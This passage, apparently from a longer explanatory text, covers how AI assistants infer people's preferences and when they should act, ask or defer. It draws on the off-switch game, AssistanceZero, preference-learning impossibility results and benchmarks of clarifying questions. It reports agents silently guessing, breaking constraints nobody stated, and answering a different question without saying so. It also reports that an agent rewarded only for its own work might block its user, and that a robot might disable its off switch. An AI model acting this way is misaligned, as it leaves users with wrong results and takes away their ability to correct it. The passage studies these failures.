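The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utilities. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore behave exactly like a careful person with weak ones, which is another form of the problem of scale. Benavoli and colleagues use a model similar to the Boltzmann rule, in which a person adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks the one with the higher total. In both models, she chooses at random between equally good options and almost always picks the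 better one when the gap in utility is large.

### When the assistant misjudges how people choose

Suppose the traveller's true β is 0.1 but the assistant assumes it is 1. If her first three bookings are all near the conference hall, the assistant becomes 99.8% sure that she prefers such hotels, when it should be only 65% sure. It will see no reason to check with her, although it will be wrong in about one such case in three.

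The opposite mistake is to assume too low a β, which makes the assistant learn too little from her choices. If her true β is 1 and the assistant assumes 0.1, then after she books conference hotels nine times out of ten, it is only 83% sure that she prefers them, when it should be practically certain. It will keep asking her questions that she has already answered by her choices.

An assistant can correct such mistakes by watching how consistently she chooses, but only if her errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also err systematically, through biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Suppose the traveller always books the first hotel on the list, which is the conference hotel, though she would like the river hotel better. With β = 1, five such bookings give odds of 22,000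 to 1 that she prefers the conference hotel. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays this wrong conclusion, because fifty bookings then produce the same odds. The Boltzmann rule treats her errors as independent, so it makes fifty identical mistakes in a row very unlikely.

The rule's result also depends on how the assistant counts options. If three websites list the river hotel and the assistant treats them as three options, one booking of the conference hotel raises its confidence to 94% instead of 88%, because she seems to have turned down three alternatives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this problem in a task where a robot infers what someone is building from where she puts blocks. It treats placements that differ only in position or direction as one action.

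### When the person is teaching

So far the traveller has booked hotels without considering what the assistant will infer. In an assistance game she has a reason to consider it, as did the woman who made one staple and one paperclip so that the robot would go on to make both. Researchers call a person's actions *pedagogic* if she chooses them partly to teach, and call a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions as partly meant to teach.

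The block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows what a robot misses if it is not pragmatic. A person and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes, one low and one tall, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will finish either shape. If she wants the low shape, she has to put the next block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can put it at the side or on top, since that shape needs a block in each place.

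Suppose the robot gives the low shape a probability of 1/4 and assumes that she thinks only about building. Someone who wants the low shape would always choose the side, while someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, the probability of the low shape rises to

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it finishes that one. It would have done the same if she had put the block on top, so a person who wants the low shape cannot get it, whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot's starting probability for the low shape is below 1/3. A higher β would not help, because the calculation already assumes that she makes no mistakes.

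Now suppose she knows how this robot reasons and that it sometimes responds badly. If she wants the tall shape, she should put her block on top, because that rules out the low one. A pragmatic robot can work this out too, so it expects a block at the side only from someone who wants the low shape, and one such block is enough to convince it that she does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that, in a class of games where the players can match each goal to a distinguishing action, this single round of reasoning about each other yields an optimal solution to the whole game.

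A pragmatic robot can build the wrong shape if the person is not teaching. With the probabilities above, a pragmatic robot and a person who teaches build the right shape every time. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 75% of the time. If the person thinks only about building, the pragmatic robot still treats every block at the side as a request for the low shape, so it is right only 62.5% of the time.

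The paper's answer to this worry is that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. In this example the extra control seems worth the errors. The literal robot makes errors only with people who want the low shape, and they can do nothing about it, whereas someone the pragmatic robot misunderstands can put her block on top next time.

### Solving larger games

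Most assistance games last more than one move, so the robot has to plan for what it may learn later. The number of possible future beliefs grows too quickly for exact calculation. Laidlaw and colleagues' approximate method, AssistanceZero, can handle the 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals in their Minecraft game. Only the human player sees the blueprint of the house. The player and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and ten types of block, counting air, and have more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal adds one point, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

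AssistanceZero uses a neural network because it cannot assign a probability to every house separately. The network estimates from the history of play which type of block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero then simulates different sequences of actions and scores them by their average reward over the predicted goals. If the human outlines a foundation, the assistant can dig it out long before it can predict what the roof will look like.

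Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. Working with a simulated human, its basic version built none of the house, and the best of several improved versions built 7%. AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. PPO probably failed because a sensible guess about an unseen house often loses a point, so early in training it mostly learned not to place blocks. One of the improved versions rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place more blocks.

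The assistant also needed a model of the human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, in 18 sessions, and compared several models with the recordings:

| Model of the human | Error in predicting real actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitates recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
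| Imitates recorded people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model that approximates the Boltzmann rule predicted people's actions very badly and built much faster than they did. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combines imitation and planning.

The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with real people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with an expert human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced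 blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced blocks.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can improve an assistant's help even when there are very many possible goals. But the researchers had given the participants precise goals. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This assistant would do better by asking questions when a request was unclear. But it would also learn how simulated users behave, and the Minecraft results show how much a poor simulation can differ from real people.

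AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for their repeated game, in which the two players start without any agreed meaning for each other's actions. Even finding a good pair of policies is hard, with about 30 billion pairs to choose from when there are ten possible preferences and each player has five actions. They show that efficient algorithms can earn a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

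The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero as play continues. Playing ten thousand times as many rounds would cut that average to about a tenth. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total grows only as T<sup>1/2</sup>, and the same increase in rounds would cut the average to about a hundredth.

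The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm as well. She has to compute a joint plan from her past preferences and revise it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. People don't do this when they book hotels. The guarantee allows her preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant, so it does not cover assistants that influence what people want.

### Preferences or mistakes?

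All these methods rely on assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a robot could learn without any such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes her reasoning, habits and biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

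Suppose the traveller always takes the later of two flights. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To sleep longer | She picks what she wants |
| To leave early | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She always picks the later flight out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns a reward function into actions. They assume that a robot can already predict what a person would do in every possible situation, so observing her further cannot help. This is worse than not knowing the units of her utility function, because even the reverse of her true ranking fits the evidence. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

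Favouring simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't rule out absurd accounts of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any complete explanation of a person also generates her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. A little extra code turns that shortest program into a complete explanation, such as one in which she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. This absurd explanation is therefore about as simple as a complete explanation can be. Simplicity also can't separate her real preferences from their exact opposites, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program.

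The realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. The proofs also assume a programming language in which the small additions are short, though this would fail only in a contrived language.

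The Boltzmann rule excludes reversed preferences only because it requires β to be positive. If β were −1, a person would tend to pick what she likes less. If she preferred the river hotel by 2 units, she would book the conference hotel with probability 0.88, the same as a person with β = 1 who prefers the conference hotel by 2 units. Every booking is equally likely under both explanations, so observing more bookings never changes the odds between them.

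Armstrong compares this with physics in a blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could separate this theory from Einstein's, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants predictions. With preferences it matters a great deal, because an AI decides what to do for a person based on its theory of what she wants. In a reader's example from the comments, one AI concludes that a man drinks coffee because he likes it, and another that he would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. Both predict the same behaviour, but the first brings him coffee and the second helps him give it up. The same reader adds that an AI could regard *not* taking heroin as a mistake, since people who try it then behave as if they want it.

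### What assumptions and better data can do

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree on what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as rational and which desires are likely, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a robot needs some too.

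Even a weak assumption can be enough to infer someone's preferences for many purposes. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 99% chance that the traveller's β is 1 and a 1% chance that it is −1. After enough bookings, it will be 99% sure that she prefers the hotel she keeps choosing. It can never become more certain than that. That is enough for booking hotels, but it may not be enough for an irreversible decision about someone's life.

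Subtler biases are harder to account for. Owain Evans and colleagues have written programs that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This helps if the program's list of possible biases includes the one the person has. If the list leaves something out, the program can make an error like that of Hadfield-Menell's coffee robot, which took its owner's lighter drinks for mistakes. People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

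A robot can also learn how people make mistakes by watching them pursue goals that it already knows. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in Minecraft, where the blueprint showed what each participant was trying to build. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the robot learns the goal from a source other than the person's behaviour. But the robot must assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they have no blueprint.

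Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem either, because answering a question is also behaviour. A robot can learn from the answer only if it assumes that the person understands their own wishes and is willing to reveal them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely combination of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand, and be flattering him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, her reward under one explanation is exactly the negative of her reward under the other. Asking Alice may not reveal which explanation is right, because if she is trying to seduce Bob, she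 is unlikely to say so during the game.

A robot that could inspect Alice's reasoning could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but it would still have to know which parts of her reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob. An observer could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually show a human observer which she relied on, but only because the observer already makes many assumptions about people.

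*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people reveal more about their preferences when they make decisions while unsure of the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose test has ruled out a dangerous disease, so letting the traveller go reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

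In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. As in the study of language models' diagnoses, the doctor minimizes her expected loss by treating whenever q is at least c. If she treats patients with a 12% risk and sends home those with an 8% risk, her c must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. If it is 0.1, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If every patient's risk were either 0 or 100%, her decisions would fit any value of c between 0 and 1.

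The number of decisions needed to find the doctor's threshold c within a margin ε is proportional to 1/(p<sub>c</sub>ε), where p<sub>c</sub> measures how often cases arise near c. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, finding c to within 0.01 takes on the order of a hundred decisions. The method also works, under certain conditions, for a doctor who ignores some of the relevant information.

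This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Laidlaw and Russell rule out a perverse doctor by assuming that the doctor thinks correct decisions are better than incorrect ones and tries to keep her expected loss low. They also assume that the observer knows how likely each patient is to be ill. They show that if we assume people are trying to do well, we can learn exactly how they trade one kind of error against another, and that difficult cases are the ones to study.

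### Forcing a choice between incomparable options

Inconsistent choices can also come from incomplete preferences, when a person has to pick between options she cannot rank. This often happens in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method for training language models. A model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that score well. They usually fit the reward model with the Boltzmann rule for two options, which treats inconsistent choices as noise.

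Benavoli and colleagues model a person who must choose between answers that her two utility functions rank differently. She gives the first function a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, but w varies a little each time she chooses. Suppose one answer scores 1 unit higher than the other on helpfulness and 1 unit lower on caution. If her weight on helpfulness averages 0.6, the helpful answer is better by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will fall below one half about 16% of the time, and she will then pick the cautious answer.

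Now suppose an answer is better by 0.2 for both helpfulness and caution. Its average advantage is again 0.2, but she will pick it every time, since no weighting favours the other one. A learner with one utility function and a fixed β has to predict the same error rate in both cases. In general, if the first answer's advantage is d<sub>1</sub> under one utility function and d<sub>2</sub> under the other, she picks it with probability of about

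Φ( (t·d<sub>1</sub> + (1 − t)·d<sub>2</sub>) / (τ·|d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>|) )

where t is her average weight on the first utility function, τ is the weight's standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person appears most erratic when the two options differ greatly in opposite directions. Ordinary models of bounded rationality expect the most errors between options that are nearly the same.

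A reward model trained on her choices will learn something close to the average, with 60% of the weight on helpfulness. It will not represent that she was torn, and it will treat her minority answers as careless errors. This also affects deference. Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine that models a person as error-prone, and has no uncertainty about what she wants, will never find it best to defer to her. She may have been perfectly rational and looked unreliable only because the form didn't let her answer "I can't compare these".

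Their remedy is to add that box and learn several utility functions at once. In a simulation, a learner was given 100 choices among 60 options, in which the simulated person could keep more than one option when her two utility functions disagreed. It recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that didn't affect her choices. However, the learner had to be given the number of functions, and estimating several generally takes more data than estimating one.

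Benavoli and colleagues call the current training procedure "flawed from the start", which is too strong for the many comparisons in which one answer is simply better, but fairer for questions on which people's values conflict. For those questions, a button marked "equally good" would not be enough, because it would not separate ties from answers that a person can't compare. A developer could tell the two apart by improving one answer a little and asking the person again. The improvement would reliably break a tie, but might not settle a choice between answers the person can't compare.

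## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

An assistant often has to decide something before it knows what a person wants, however carefully it has studied her choices. It can act on its best guess, ask her first or leave the matter alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this decision into a short game. A robot has an action in mind, which would be worth some amount U to the human it serves. U may be negative, and only the human knows it. The robot moves first and has three options:

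- act at once, which gives her U
- switch itself off, which gives her 0
- defer, which means telling her what it would like to do and waiting

As in any assistance game, the robot and the human receive the same payoff. If the robot defers, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields a payoff of U, or switches it off, which yields 0. Acting at once includes anything that prevents the human from making this decision, such as disabling the off switch.

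### The hotel example

Russell illustrates the game in *Human Compatible* with an example that Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through. Alice has an AI assistant called Rob, which is considering an expensive hotel for her. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, compared with 0 for no booking. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, so it beats doing nothing. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

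0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Asking the question gains 8 units on average, because without it there is a 40% chance that Rob books a hotel she dislikes, and the average loss when that happens is 20 units.

Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average. If he asks first, Alice would approve nine times in ten, and the bookings she approves would be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but asking gains only 0.5 over booking at once.

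### Why deferring is never worse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options, provided the human approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The proof is short. A human who chooses this way turns every U into max(U, 0), meaning U if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each possible U, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. Its average is therefore at least as high as the average from acting and the average from doing nothing. The gain from deferring, Δ, is the difference between its average and the higher of those two, which works out as

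Δ = min{ E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)] }

The first term is the expected harm that her veto prevents, and the second is the expected benefit that her approval makes possible. In the first hotel example they are 8 and 18. The gain from asking is the smaller of the two, because without asking the robot would have taken the better of its other options, acting or doing nothing. If the robot is certain that the action is good, the first term is zero, so asking gains nothing.

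Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ, the gain from asking, for a robot whose beliefs about U, the action's value, follow a normal distribution. The gain rises with the robot's uncertainty and falls as the average of U moves further above or below zero. With a standard deviation of 10, asking gains 4.0 if the action is worth 0 on average, 0.8 if it is worth 10, and less than 0.1 if it is worth 20.

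The result is an instance of a theorem about the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Neth sets out the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent will learn one of several possible answers E and then choose among actions f, then

Σ p(E) · max<sub>f</sub> E[f | E] ≥ max<sub>f</sub> E[f]

The left side is the value of choosing after hearing the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Rob can book the hotel or do nothing, and Alice can approve or refuse. If she approves, the hotel is worth 30 on average, so Rob should book it. If she refuses, it is worth −20, so he should do nothing. The left side is again 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

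Her answer is useful only because it depends on what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such an answer with an off switch that lightning or some other random event might trigger. If a coin toss decided whether the booking went ahead, deferring would be worth 5 and booking at once would be worth 10, so Rob would do better to book. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and loses nothing by learning. An agent can lose its reason to defer when such assumptions fail or when people make mistakes, but what it loses by learning matters even if everything else goes well.

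### Putting a price on a question

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three costs of asking. A question interrupts the person, holds up the work until she replies, and makes her trust the agent less if it happens too often. Suppose all this costs Alice c units per question. Acting is still worth E[U] and doing nothing is still worth 0, but asking is now worth E[max(U, 0)] − c. Rob should ask when

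Δ > c

If asking a question loses 1 unit of value, Rob should ask in the first hotel example, where the gain from the answer is 8, and book without asking in the second, where it is 0.5. When Rob's uncertainty spans 100 units around an average of m, as in both examples, this gain is (50 − |m|)²/200. If asking loses 1 unit, Rob should do nothing when m is below about −36, ask when it is between about −36 and 36, and book when it is above about 36. If asking loses more than 12.5 units, Rob should never ask.

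The theorem guaranteed deference only because it assumed that asking had no drawbacks. If asking has any drawback, however small, an assistant that has learned enough about Alice will stop consulting her. Alice would want this if the assistant's beliefs are accurate, but an overconfident assistant will also stop asking.

Whether an agent should ask depends on what is at stake as well as on how sure it is. Say Rob is 99% certain that deleting some old files would be worth 10 to Alice, but there is a 1% chance that it would be worth −500. Deleting them without asking is worth 4.9 on average and asking first is worth 9.9, so asking adds 5. That is ten times the gain in the second hotel example, where Rob was 90% sure that she would like the hotel. If the burden of answering a question takes 1 off its value, a rule to ask whenever Rob is less than 95% sure would be wrong in both cases, because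 he would ask about the hotel and delete the files without asking.

The wording of the question also affects its value. Suppose Rob could instead book a plain hotel that is certainly worth 20 to Alice, and the expensive one is worth between −40 and 60. Without asking, Rob should book the plain hotel. If he proposes the expensive hotel without mentioning the plain one, Alice will approve whenever it is better than nothing, and the result is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 on average. If he asks her to choose between the two, she will pick the expensive one only when it is worth more than 20, and the result is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28 on average.

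An agent that evaluates each question separately can also ask too few questions. Suppose Rob is booking a rental car for Alice, with a choice of two sizes and two pickup places, and each of the four combinations is equally likely to be the one she wants. The right combination is worth 10, any other is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Guessing both the size and the place has an expected value of −5, so Rob should do nothing if he can't ask. Learning only one of them raises the expected value of booking to 0, which is no better than doing nothing, so neither question has any value by itself. If Rob asks both, he can make a booking worth 10.

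### How often language-model agents ask

Language-model agents do not normally do these calculations, but researchers can test whether they behave as if they did. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already do, at least in part, and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, such as the goal, a constraint, an input like a file's location, or the context. They then ran agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the missing information mattered, and kept 285 versions. A language model with the full instructions played the user and answered questions.

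Researchers selected 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could do using software tools. With full instructions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task. With incomplete instructions, it succeeded on 47% of the tasks, and on 78% when it could also ask the user questions. The user's answers helped, but the agent did not obtain everything it needed.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three of the same models 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions, drawn from Pu and colleagues' collection. The share of runs in which each model asked at least one question varied greatly between tests:

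| Model | Tool use (Pu and colleagues) | Code repair (Pu and colleagues) | Office work (Pu and colleagues) | Office work (Gulati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The models rank in the same order every time, but how often they ask varies widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs in one study of office work and 23% in the other. The choice of tasks and the set-up must account for much of this difference. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The rates differed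 more between harnesses than between models. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that asks sensibly in one product will do so in another.

### Guessing without telling the user

Huang and colleagues' benchmark has 48 tasks. Each task has one complete set of instructions and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, one version of a scheduling task leaves out a ban on accessing certain material. The researchers ran all seven versions of each task three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it respected the constraints in the complete instructions.

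| Instructions | Finished | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Missing constraints are harder to notice than a missing goal, because an agent without its constraints finishes as often as before but breaks them every time, while an agent without a goal often gets stuck. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by assigning each run in which an agent asked a question that agent's average result with complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing.

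The 0% figure doesn't estimate how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary use, because the test included tools that tempted them into forbidden actions. The result still shows a limit of the rule for asking, though it may seem unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. The agent works out Δ from its own beliefs, so if it gives almost no probability to an unstated ban, it will see almost no value in asking about one, however much harm the answer would prevent. If the hotel were really worth between −40 and 60 but Rob believed it was worth between −10 and 90, Rob would put the gain from asking at 0.5, when it was really 8. If each question lowered the payoff by 1, Rob would then book without asking.

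Silent guesses are harder to detect in research reports, because reports don't have to pass a test. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They first collected conversations in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question, then technical terms, then preferences about the answer.

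Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. For example, "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers" in a question about the risk of brain haemorrhage. They gave the complete and incomplete versions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. Removing even one detail made the answers significantly worse at meeting the needs expressed in the complete question. The agents often didn't notice that information was missing, and when they did, they often continued without asking for it. Their search terms came less from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training.

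The citations supported the answers' claims about as well as before. A person who asks a vague question therefore gets a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question, with little sign that it isn't the one she asked.

### Asking too much or too late

Asking about everything does not solve the problem. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. Pu and colleagues had another language model check the questions for faults. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any, the highest share of the five models.

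Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive a question would seem by adding a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. One note described a supervisor who was present and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
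| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked fewer questions when interruptions would bother the user more, as it should. The extra questions brought diminishing returns. With no note, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the executive note and gained 6.6 points. With the supervisor note, it asked another 80 and gained only 2.3 more. The agent did best without a note if one question is as bad for the user as losing between about 0.03 and 0.11 points. But the agent got its guidance on how freely to ask from the notes, so the experiment doesn't show that it would work out for itself how much an interruption bothers the user.

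The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, an agent spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters. They model this loss as

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. A question about a hotel is worth nothing after the agent has made a booking it can't cancel. Asking at the very start has a drawback too, since the agent may be about to find the answer in a file.

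To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues turned off the agents' ability to ask and inserted the missing information at fixed points. This table gives the average probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool use | Input, tool use | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
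| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learns its goal early does almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it halfway through barely helps. Missing inputs do less damage at first, probably because the agent can find some of them on its own. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, since telling the agent its goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

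When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask freely in the office tasks, they asked their first questions on average 43% and 50% of the way through. It is unclear how much they lost by waiting, because information about the goal made little difference at any point in these tasks. In the tool-use tasks, that would be much too late to clarify a goal.

### Asking what the person cannot answer

If a person will say "I don't know" whatever the truth is, her answer can't change what the agent should do, so the net value of asking her is −c. Coding assistants often ask such questions, because the details that would help them most are hidden inside the software. Someone reporting a bug can paste in an error message but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run.

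Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask better questions about incomplete bug reports. They first measured which missing details were most associated with failure. Error messages and similar evidence came first, though the differences between categories were within the margin of error. In training, CLARITI earned rewards for four things:

- asking for something that is not already in the report
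- avoiding stock questions that would fit any bug
- asking for something the user can supply, which the researchers took to mean anything in the original, complete report
- asking about the kinds of detail that most affect success

A separate coding agent then tried to fix 250 bugs using the answers, which came from a simulated user.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
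|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

GPT-5 and CLARITI did about equally well, with a difference of only three bugs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the coding agent works from.

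This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Without that reward, the model's answerability score fell only from 0.373 to 0.341. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, scored 0.339, and its questions still led to fixes for 29.6% of bugs. Even CLARITI's own score means the user could answer fewer than four in ten of its questions.

### Training a model to ask

Simply telling a model to ask when something is unclear works badly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried several prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous because they left out a detail such as the year. When told to answer directly, the model never asked for clarification. When required to ask a question first, it gave worse answers. When allowed to decide for itself, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous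 questions and 41% of the clear ones.

Their training method, CIGAsk, separates the decision to ask from the quality of the question. For an ambiguous query, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. For a clear one, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for holding back. It also earns a reward for each question according to how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer:

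log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

After training, the model asked about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. When trained without the first reward, it asked about only 17% of ambiguous queries, and without the second, its questions were less useful. The trained model may still annoy people. If 16% of queries are ambiguous, as in this collection, about three in five of its questions will be about queries that were already clear.

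*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar reward to customer-service tasks, using a small separate model that could interrupt the main agent to question the customer. Before training, the small model interrupted 4.2 times per task on average, and success fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it interrupted 1.3 times and success rose to 17.8%. The simulated customer in training gave information only in reply to specific questions, so the small model couldn't earn its reward by asking for "more details" every time.

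Both methods reward the amount of information an answer gives, which can differ from its value for the decision. In the second hotel example, the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Rob could ask Alice whether it is worth more than 40 to her. Yes and no are equally likely, so no other yes-or-no question could tell Rob more about her preferences. But Rob would book the hotel after either answer, so the question has no value. Asking whether she wants the hotel at all gives Rob about half as much information, since she will probably say yes, but it is worth 0.5 because he would skip the booking if she said no.

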